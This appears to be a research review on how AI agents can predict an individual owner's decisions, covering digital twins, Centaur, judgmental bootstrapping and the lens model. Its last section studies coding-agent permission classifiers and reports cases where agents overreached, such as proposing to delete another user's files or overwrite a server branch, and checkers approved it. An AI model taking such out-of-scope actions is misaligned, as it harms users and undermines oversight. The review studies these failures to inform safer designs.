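Toubia, Gui and colleagues (*Twin-2K-500*, 2025) put about 500 questions to 2,058 Americans over three sessions, then repeated 88 of them two weeks later. With credit for near misses, people's second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy. A language model that had seen their other answers scored 71.7%. Researchers often correct for people's inconsistency by dividing the model's accuracy by people's own, a method *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also describes. Here that gives 88%.

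That figure is easy to misread without a baseline for random guessing, which scored 62.9% in a later study of the same people. If guessing would have scored about the same on these questions, the model's score was a little under halfway between guessing and people's agreement with themselves.

Nor is self-agreement a strict upper limit. Suppose the owner says yes to the same coffee offer 80% of the time, depending on their mood. Two of their answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a predictor that always forecasts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. No predictor can beat 80% without information about the owner's mood, and the best possible negative log-likelihood is about 0.50. (Being steadier than the person can also be an advantage when a model has to decide in their place.)

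### Centaur

Centaur is the best-known general-purpose predictor of human choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, using 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments were written out as text and covered memory, gambling, learning from rewards and many other topics. The team trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

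Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, equivalent to giving people's choices a typical probability of 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well when the team added a third machine to a familiar game about choosing between slot machines, scoring 0.42 against Llama's 0.62. On logic problems, which its training data had excluded, it scored 1.65 against 1.92, a smaller relative improvement.

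In these tests, Centaur always saw the person's actual choices up to that point. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) examined how it behaves when it plays a whole game by itself, with only its own earlier choices to go on. They illustrate the difference with two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. The rule "same as last time" predicts a human player quite well, because it misses only the few rounds in which the player switches machines, but it may never switch when it plays the game alone.

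Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in the slot-machine game better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama's own play looked more natural. The choices in this test came from a simulated learner rather than people, but Namazova and colleagues had human data for another game. In that game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur didn't reproduce this effect, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored like people in the same kind of game. On a card-sorting task that was new to Centaur, a specialised model was better at both predicting people's choices and playing like them.

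If an agent runs a household for months on its own forecasts and treats each one as a decision the owner actually made, it may keep buying coffee long after the owner has switched to tea. Regular audits would help because they add the owner's real decisions to the record.

Critics have also suspected that Centaur mostly copies patterns in people's past choices and makes little use of the problem those people face. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on smaller models trained on the same data. They replaced what participants had seen and been told with placeholders such as "some points", and the models' average performance across 27 experiments fell below chance. So the models use the content of the task, at least in experiments like those they were trained on. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging such a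 model requires examining its training data carefully.

### From one task to another

Centaur's training data don't link a person's choices across experiments, so it could not learn how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data with those links in *Cross-Centaur*. About 600 people each did two of four groups of tasks, with three tasks in each group. The researchers then trained a model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from their record on another.

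They compared it with a version of Centaur they had retrained on the same small language model, with 8 billion parameters. The table gives negative log-likelihoods for new participants when the record came from a different group of tasks.

| Choices to predict | Retrained Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Trading off risk, reward and delay | 0.802 | 0.720 |
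| Sorting and estimating | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.204 | 1.160 |

The gains are small. The largest gain, for decisions about risk and delay, raises the typical probability assigned to the person's actual choice from roughly 45% to 49%.

Some of the benefit Cross-Centaur gets from a person's record would come from anyone's record. Asano and colleagues also ran it with no record and with another person's record. On risk and delay, it scored 0.889 with no record, 0.858 with a stranger's and 0.790 with the person's own (lower is better), so the stranger's record gave about a third of the improvement. It gave about three quarters of the improvement for sorting and estimating, but only a tenth for sharing and cooperating. It makes sense that how someone treats other people would be more personal than how they estimate a quantity.

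### Digital twins

A **digital twin** is a language model given data about one individual so that it answers as that individual would, like the model Toubia and colleagues tested. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes earlier twins, built from interviews and surveys, that matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 86% as accurately as those people matched their own answers when they took it again.

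In a harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited Toubia's participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or apply for a job. Each digital twin was a language model given one person's answers to all of the earlier questions. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same model with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and with no information about the person.

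| What the model knew | Accuracy, with credit for near misses | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Giving the model a person's answers to more than two hours of questions made its predictions barely more accurate than giving it only demographics such as age, income and politics. The answers did help the model tell people apart, which the correlation measures, though a correlation of 0.20 is still weak. Suppose one person rates their lack of control at 2 out of 7 and another at 4. A model with only demographics might predict 3 for both, while the twins, which also have each person's answers, might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one, but the twins get the order right.

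The twins' answers mostly stayed too close to the answers the language model would have given anyway. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so an agent built this way would serve some owners better than others.

Newer models haven't fixed this. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several on Toubia's data and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, no real improvement on the original 71.7%. Most correlations on single questions were below 0.30. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same pattern in personality questionnaires, where models often had a low average error but didn't tell individuals apart.

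### Real trades

People answering surveys have little at stake, but users of the website Polymarket bet money on future events. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used public records from 2,000 Polymarket accounts to test how well language models could predict which side of a bet an account would end up on and whether its next trade would be a purchase or a sale.

Without any history, accuracy was 53.1% on the final side and 52.9% on the next trade. With history, the best results were 73.2% and 75.4%, both from GPT-5.4. A written profile of the trader worked best for predicting the final side. The raw list of recent trades worked best for predicting the next trade, where the model's accuracy with a profile was only 69.1%. Profiles chosen at random did worse than relevant ones, so the benefit didn't come only from giving the model more to read.

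These gains are far larger than the twins', probably because the history consists of the same kind of decision as the one being predicted. A shopping agent with two years of a person's grocery orders has that kind of history when it orders groceries, but not when it books a holiday. It is also not certain whose decisions were predicted, because one person can control several accounts and some accounts may be bots. A bot that follows a rule might well be easier to predict than a person.

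### What people say they will do

An agent's owner has often told it what they intend to do, which gives it another source of evidence. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use such statements. In their data, 42 students played short games against chatbots. In every round, the student could talk to the chatbot before choosing to cooperate with it or betray it for a higher score. Eight open models predicted each choice.

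In rounds where a student had announced a decision, the models were right 73% of the time when they could see the current game's earlier choices. Adding the round's conversation raised this only to 74%, because accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when students kept their word but fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

The models gave too much weight to what the students said they would do, but ignoring it would also have been a mistake. When a student announced a move they had not yet made in that game, the models gave a 13% chance of follow-through based on past choices alone, and 69% after reading the conversation. The students actually followed through 40% of the time. When the researchers added a list of what the student had said and then done in each earlier round, the average forecast fell to 40%, matching the actual rate. There were only 53 such rounds, but an agent can easily keep a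 similar record of what a person says they will do and what they then do.

The models also made errors about individual chatbots that cancelled out in the average. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with a chatbot designed to be agreeable and 54.5% with an extraverted one, but the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. Averaged over all the chatbots, the predicted rate was only 0.1 percentage points below the real one.

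### Too rational

Some errors in predicting choices run in the same direction for nearly everyone. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. The textbook answer is the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the textbook answer. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the textbook answer but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to what people had chosen.

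People make a similar mistake about each other. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.97 between the inferences that models and people made about a stranger's preferences from the stranger's choices. A forecast can therefore seem sensible to everyone who reviews it and still be wrong about the person.

Several models newer than GPT-4o have the same problem. In a well-known scenario about a vaccine's risks, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the newer models' twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. A predictor with this bias would tend to predict that an owner will buy a year's supply of coffee at 60% off because it is good value. Many owners would turn it down because $280 is a lot to spend on coffee at once.

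### Too well behaved

Training a language model to be helpful can make it worse at predicting people's decisions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base models, which haven't had this training, and aligned models, which have. They tested the models on 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing other repeated games. The base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the aligned model's did in 22. Base models still predicted better when the models were told to predict what a human would do.

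Aligned models predicted people's decisions better than base models in games played only once, winning 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between lotteries, winning 62 to 28. The advantage also switched from aligned to base models within the longer games. In bargaining, aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, and base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that aligned models predict behaviour people approve of. That works for a single simple choice, where people tend to behave much as theory recommends. Over several rounds, people start to bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. In the standard theory of preference training, the trained model gives an answer a probability proportional to

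(base probability) × e^(reward/β)

where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Suppose the base model gives a 30% chance that a player will retaliate against an insulting offer and a 70% chance that they will stay calm. If human raters' preferences give calm a reward 2β higher, its weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the chance of retaliation falls to about 5%. The players haven't changed at all.

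In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in a much larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants. The average effect was small, but in one family of models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in an early generation to 0.16 in a recent one. They found the loss in every kind of experiment, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that alignment helped with one-off choices. Binz and colleagues scored the forecasts by log-likelihood rather than correlation, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both teams tested only open models, because companies don't release the base versions of their best ones.

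For repeated dealings with the same people, asking the assistant what its owner would say may be the wrong way to build a predictor. A developer could instead use a separate model, preferably one trained on what people do. In the 2026 experiments, Centaur predicted people better than the model it was trained from, even on tasks outside its training data, so further training doesn't have to make forecasts worse.

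### What an agent for one person needs

A company deciding which coffee to stock needs only a group average, since its errors about individual customers can cancel out. Peng and colleagues calculate that even the twins' average answer was only about as close to the truth as the average of a random sample of ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because they tend to err in the same direction.

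An agent acting for one person has to predict that person's decisions, so it doesn't benefit when errors cancel across a population. Describing the person to the agent may not help. When Binz and colleagues gave models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details, individual predictions hardly changed. The Polymarket results suggest that past decisions of the same kind are much more useful.

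The agent also needs forecasts for situations it hasn't met before, and these are the hardest to get right. Oh and Gobet found that, on the experiments used in training, models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 0.509 and 0.537, about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 new experiments, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and most did worse than a larger model with no training on human choices. Cross-Centaur's advantage also shrank on the twelve tasks left out of its training. It beat the retrained Centaur on nine of them, usually by less than 0.01, and lost on the other three.

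An agent could therefore predict weekly grocery orders reliably but do little better than guessing on a non-refundable bulk order at 3 a.m. Its average score would still be good because grocery orders are much more common. Developers should test both accuracy and calibration separately on unusual decisions. Predictions that are right three times in four are still useful if the agent can identify which ones are uncertain and leave those decisions to the owner.

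## Can a model of a person decide better than the person?

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that when a forecast and a person disagree, the person is often the one who is wrong, even if the forecast comes from a simple formula fitted only to that person's past judgments. Such a formula is called a **model of the judge**, and using it in the person's place is called judgmental bootstrapping. Its advantage over the person is usually small and depends on the kind of decision.

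Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reported the best-known test. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had looked at the test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings. Each patient had 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation:

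predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

The x's are the patient's scores, and the b's are the weights that best reproduce that psychologist's ratings. The fitting did not use the diagnoses.

Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Source of the rating | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
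| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the group's average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. Models fitted to only 123 patients were more accurate than the psychologists in 79% of the comparisons on the remaining 738. Models fitted to 86 patients were more accurate in 72%.

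The gain from modelling a person is real but small, and the average of all 29 psychologists' judgments did better than the typical model. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse than the average itself. Goldberg thought pooling several people's judgments might generally work better than modelling one person, but pooling takes more work because everyone has to judge every case.

### Why the formula wins

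Goldberg explains this by saying that a clinician "has his days". People get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they give different ratings to the same set of scores. This random variation can only make the ratings less accurate, and the formula removes it by always giving the same scores the same rating. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) similarly describes the formula as extracting a person's underlying policy from their variable behaviour. It adds that people are good at choosing which facts to look at but bad at combining them.

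The formula also loses something, because a weighted sum can't express everything a person knows. The lens model equation, which builds on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows how the gain and the loss trade off:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The facts available to the judge are called cues. The terms are:

- **r** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
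- **Re** is the predictability of the truth, the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- **Rs** is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that fits them best.
- **G** is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is high if the judge tends to be right about things the sums miss.

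The model of the judge is perfectly consistent and has nothing left over, so its accuracy is just G·Re.

Suppose a loan officer has G = 0.9 and Rs = 0.7, and Re is 0.8. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If C is 0.1, the officer's accuracy is 0.504 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.714, or about 0.55, so the model is much more accurate. If C is 0.6, the officer's accuracy rises to about 0.76, which is higher than the model's. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.5.

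A high C can mean that the officer has information the formula lacks, perhaps from meeting the applicants. It can also mean that the officer combines the cues in a way no weighted sum can reproduce, for example by worrying about large debts only when the applicant has just changed jobs. Such an officer would have a low Rs and look inconsistent even while applying the same rule every time. Someone has to show the officer the same files twice to tell whether the judgments are really inconsistent.

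Goldberg's typical psychologist had a G of 0.68, an Re of 0.46, an Rs of about 0.77 and a C of 0.08, so the model gains about 0.07 in accuracy from perfect consistency and loses nearly 0.05 because it lacks the psychologist's extra knowledge. The difference is the model's small advantage in the table.

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, compared the equation with results from many studies and concluded that the method will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He considered the method safe to use even without data on outcomes, which is a strong claim because nobody can measure C without them.

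### How large is the gain elsewhere?

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks, most of them in laboratories. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, and the models' estimated accuracy, calculated as G·Re, was 0.64. However, the models' advantage was 0.11 over novices and only 0.01 over experts. The average C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so replacing an expert with a formula discards more useful judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth note that a real test of the models requires new cases.

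*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies that gave people feedback on their accuracy, since people rarely get such feedback at work. That left 35 studies with 1,110 models and 52 tasks. The models' average advantage over the people they modeled was 0.07. Kaufmann and Wittmann count the models as ahead in 42 tasks, but in their rounded results the models are ahead in 35, level in six and behind in 11.

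| Field | Tasks | Average gain, all judges | Average gain, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Other, such as weather and sport | 13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The differences between fields are less reliable than they appear. Psychology's average gain of 0.14 comes almost entirely from one study, in which eight students predicted other students' test scores and the gains on two of the four tasks were 0.73 and 0.67. Without that study, the average would be about 0.02. The studies in education and the miscellaneous group mostly tested novices.

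Kaufmann and Wittmann also adjusted a smaller set of tasks for measurement error and similar problems. This raised the average gain to 0.23 and reversed the pattern for expertise, making the gain larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17). In medicine, the gain rose from 0.01 to 0.35, so almost all of it depends on the adjustment. They say the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The unadjusted figures are probably the better guide to what a developer would see in practice, and they suggest that a model of an expert would save the expert's time without being noticeably more accurate.

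How the cues are prepared also matters. Dawes describes a study in which loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg later rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, and 72% of the models then beat the officers.

### Is it still the person's judgment?

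A formula can predict outcomes better than a person without containing much of that person's judgment. At the University of Oregon, Dawes compared ways of predicting how professors would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' ratings, although this was based on only 23 students. The correlation was 0.38 for a formula with weights fitted to the professors' ratings, and 0.48 for one that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college.

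Even a randomly weighted sum of a person's ratings can predict well if the weights have the right sign. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) used three sets of records on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a randomly weighted sum of the seven ratings and repeated this 10,000 times. When they used the same random weights for every candidate, the sums reliably predicted job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings did. With new random weights for each candidate, the sums did about as well as the psychologists in two of the three sets.

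An earlier paper, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes cases in which random weights with the right signs beat even models of the judges. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which facts matter and in which direction, then weighing them the same way in every case. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to act on a particular person's judgment, because two formulas can be equally accurate on average and still choose different candidates. A formula that beats the person hasn't necessarily learned what the person cares about.

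### Mistakes that survive

A formula fitted to a person's judgments removes the errors that vary from day to day but keeps the ones the person makes every time. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes an early example from 1917, in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. The experts largely agreed with each other, and a formula reproduced their ratings closely, but its correlation with the yield was small because the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. Their agreement made them look reliable, and averaging their ratings would not have helped.

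Consistency can make decisions worse when the person being modeled is biased. Armstrong says that academic reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, so researchers with such findings should hope that their reviewers are unreliable. A perfectly consistent model of a biased reviewer would always reject their papers.

Experts can also observe useful things but weight them badly. In another study that Dawes describes, pathologists recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the survival times could predict survival from the features they had recorded. A model of the pathologists' ratings did no better than the pathologists. Kaufmann and Wittmann list its advantage over them as −0.01.

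### Language models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Goldberg's test in which a language model learns one expert's judgments and its accuracy on new cases is then compared with the expert's. The closest experiments train a model on data from many people.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict the next move in online chess games. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, yet it played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose the move it considered most probable. It lost this advantage when it chose moves as often as the players in its training data did. Choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote, in which the players who avoided a blunder outvote the one who made it. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the team attributed to less variety in its training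 games. They also proved that a model can beat a single expert this way if the expert's mistakes are random. For example, if someone picks the best move 60% of the time and otherwise moves at random, a model that always picks their most common move will be right every time.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea with invented facts and simulated experts. Each expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and made errors about the rest. A language model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design, but Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, which a vote can't remove.

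A language model may not be as consistent as a formula either. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compares language models with human experts who assess people for disability support. Decisions to grant support should follow the assessed level of functioning, but neither the experts' decisions nor the models' did so reliably. A developer who wants consistency may have to use an actual formula, or at least check that the model gives the same answer when the facts are the same.

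Researchers have also begun to use the lens model to examine language models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares the weights that organisations and language models give to the same cues, which can reveal differences that an overall accuracy score would not show. *Represented but misread* (2026) separates the cues a language model represents internally from those it uses in its answer. With people, researchers can only infer which cues were used from the judgments themselves.

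### When the agent disagrees with its owner

Suppose the coffee agent has records of 150 past offers, including their prices and sizes, what the owner decided, and how much coffee went stale. It fits a formula to the owner's decisions, and one night the formula predicts that the owner will accept an offer, but the owner declines it. The owner might be tired, or might be about to give up coffee. The agent can't tell which from the formula, but it can use the records to check whether following the formula would have wasted less coffee than following the owner.

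This test requires a standard other than the owner's answer. If the aim is only to predict what the owner will tap, the tap is right by definition and the formula can never do better than the owner. The standard could be waste or the owner's considered decision. But if the agent has plenty of data on waste, it should fit its formula to the waste directly, as Goldberg's table suggests. A model of the judge is most useful when the agent has enough data on outcomes to check a formula but not enough to fit one.

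The model also needs many similar offers to learn from. Goldberg's patients all had scores on the same 11 measures, and Armstrong recommends more than 100 cases when working with real data. An owner's weekly groceries could easily supply that many, but rare bulk orders could not. Even for groceries, if the model has a better record than the owner, that is only a reason for the agent to ask the owner again in the morning.

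## Should the prediction be of the quick decision or the considered one?

The prediction should usually be of the considered decision, at least where a mistake would matter. But nearly all the available data record quick decisions, and nobody has yet shown that a machine can reliably predict considered ones. Coding agents are one case where the two can differ greatly.

A coding agent is a language model that writes software by editing files and running commands on its user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began moving subscribers to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, checks the riskier actions instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

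Users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of Claude's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Part of this gap exists because most single actions are safe and deserve approval. But a developer can face hundreds of these prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. Many developers have stopped using the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that skips them.

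To find out how much people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did no worse in long sessions than in short ones.

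A system that relied on a perfect forecast of clicks would therefore approve nearly everything. It would let a dangerous command through because the forecast would put the chance of approval at about 86%. Making the forecast more accurate would not help, because people object even less after their fiftieth prompt, and a predictor that accounted for session length would reflect that.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a research coding agent that learns from approvals in this way. When a simulated user approved 95% of its actions, the agent inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins and relaxed its checks on low-risk plans, though not on risky ones. That would suit someone who trusts the agent, but someone who has stopped reading the prompts may approve just as many actions. Asking more often may not help. In a simulation in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), more of the dangerous actions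 got through when a tiring reviewer had to check every action than when the reviewer checked about two thirds of them. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measured it.

### What the classifier estimates instead

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that estimates whether the user authorised an action. Actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project go ahead without a check. For the rest, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. It treats anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the command, because that job might belong to someone else.

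The developers also tried showing the classifier only the commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Authorisation is closer to the considered decision than a click is, but it is still not the same thing. The coffee drinker might be delighted if the agent bought a half-price grinder, despite never having mentioned grinders. A check for authorisation would stop that purchase, even though a good forecast of the considered decision would allow it. If the shop doesn't take returns, wrongly stopping a purchase is safer than wrongly making one.

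The classifier works in two passes. The first quickly flags anything doubtful, and the second reasons more slowly through the flagged actions. Anthropic's early tests used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

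The second pass removes nearly all needless interruptions but misses more overreach. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the version on the server. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. The coffee agent would make the same mistake if it took "keep the kitchen stocked" as consent to buy a year's supply of coffee that can't be returned.

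Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who were skipping the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reads each one carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The comparison with the paid testers also calls for some caution. Anthropic makes the product and commissioned the study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment with none of their own projects at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do harm, so people might well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work. The study also assumed that the testers would have refused if they had paid attention, which is reasonable for a clearly dangerous command but would not be for an ambiguous one.

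Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or their caution. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

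### When nobody has stated the rule

An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but an agent proposed deleting someone else's and its checker approved the deletion.

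The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones. Using stronger models as checkers did not meaningfully help, because in 132 of the 143 cases the action broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had looked up.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the rule, and resubmitted the same actions.

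| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ a little from the first run because the checkers don't always make the same decision twice. When the agents were given the rules and redid the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results, since the rules came from the answer key and real users would leave some out.

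Some of the remaining errors arose instead because Codex's checker treated low risk as outweighing a lack of authorisation. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

Many apparent failures to predict the considered decision therefore come from missing information about the user. If the coffee drinker tells the agent never to buy more than two months' supply, that instruction could help more than a better predictor.

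### Second thoughts in both directions

People given the chance to settle such questions in advance don't necessarily do so. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, August 2026) followed 113 people from outside the software industry through a simulated day with an assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

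Participants who ruled on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones, but the rate depended heavily on the action. They approved 88% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight, 35% of requests to read bank transactions and 21% of public posts about the trip. Some of these approvals were probably not lapses, since many people wouldn't mind the phone call even though they hadn't asked for it.

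Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 67% of the overreach they saw. Yan had also asked participants beforehand how they felt about such actions in general. Participants were later asked about 56 overreaching actions that they had said should never happen, and they approved 24.

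The earlier question was about buying an unrequested extra in general, and the later one was about a $25 lounge pass on a particular trip, so "never" wasn't necessarily the more considered decision. Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, though the study can't show how many did. It also doesn't show that writing rules makes people more lenient, because participants with rules judged only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. No one's real money or messages were at stake, and four broad rules may have been too crude to express what people wanted.

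### The inversion problem

Permission prompts are one example of a more general problem. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) argues that many algorithms predict behaviour when their designers care about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's judgment. To infer the mental state from the behaviour, the designer needs a theory of how minds produce behaviour, much as sonar needs the physics of sound to turn echoes into distances. More data improves the predictions of behaviour but doesn't supply that theory.

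Their main example is a smart pantry that restocks itself by tracking what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and copes by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that the bags are always empty and orders bigger ones. It predicts accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner wants it to stop ordering the bigger bags.

Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook. Its post-ranking algorithm placed posts by friends of another race below those by friends of the user's own race, even after the auditors allowed for the user's interest in the content. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The friend-suggestion algorithm did not show this pattern, and people choose friends more carefully than they scroll through posts. In a laboratory version, time pressure appeared to increase the bias.

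Kleinberg and colleagues accept that practised, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar, predictable settings. An owner who has bought coffee for 20 years may be right to refuse a bulk order without thinking about it. Considered answers can also be distorted, since people asked at breakfast may describe the shopper they would like to be.

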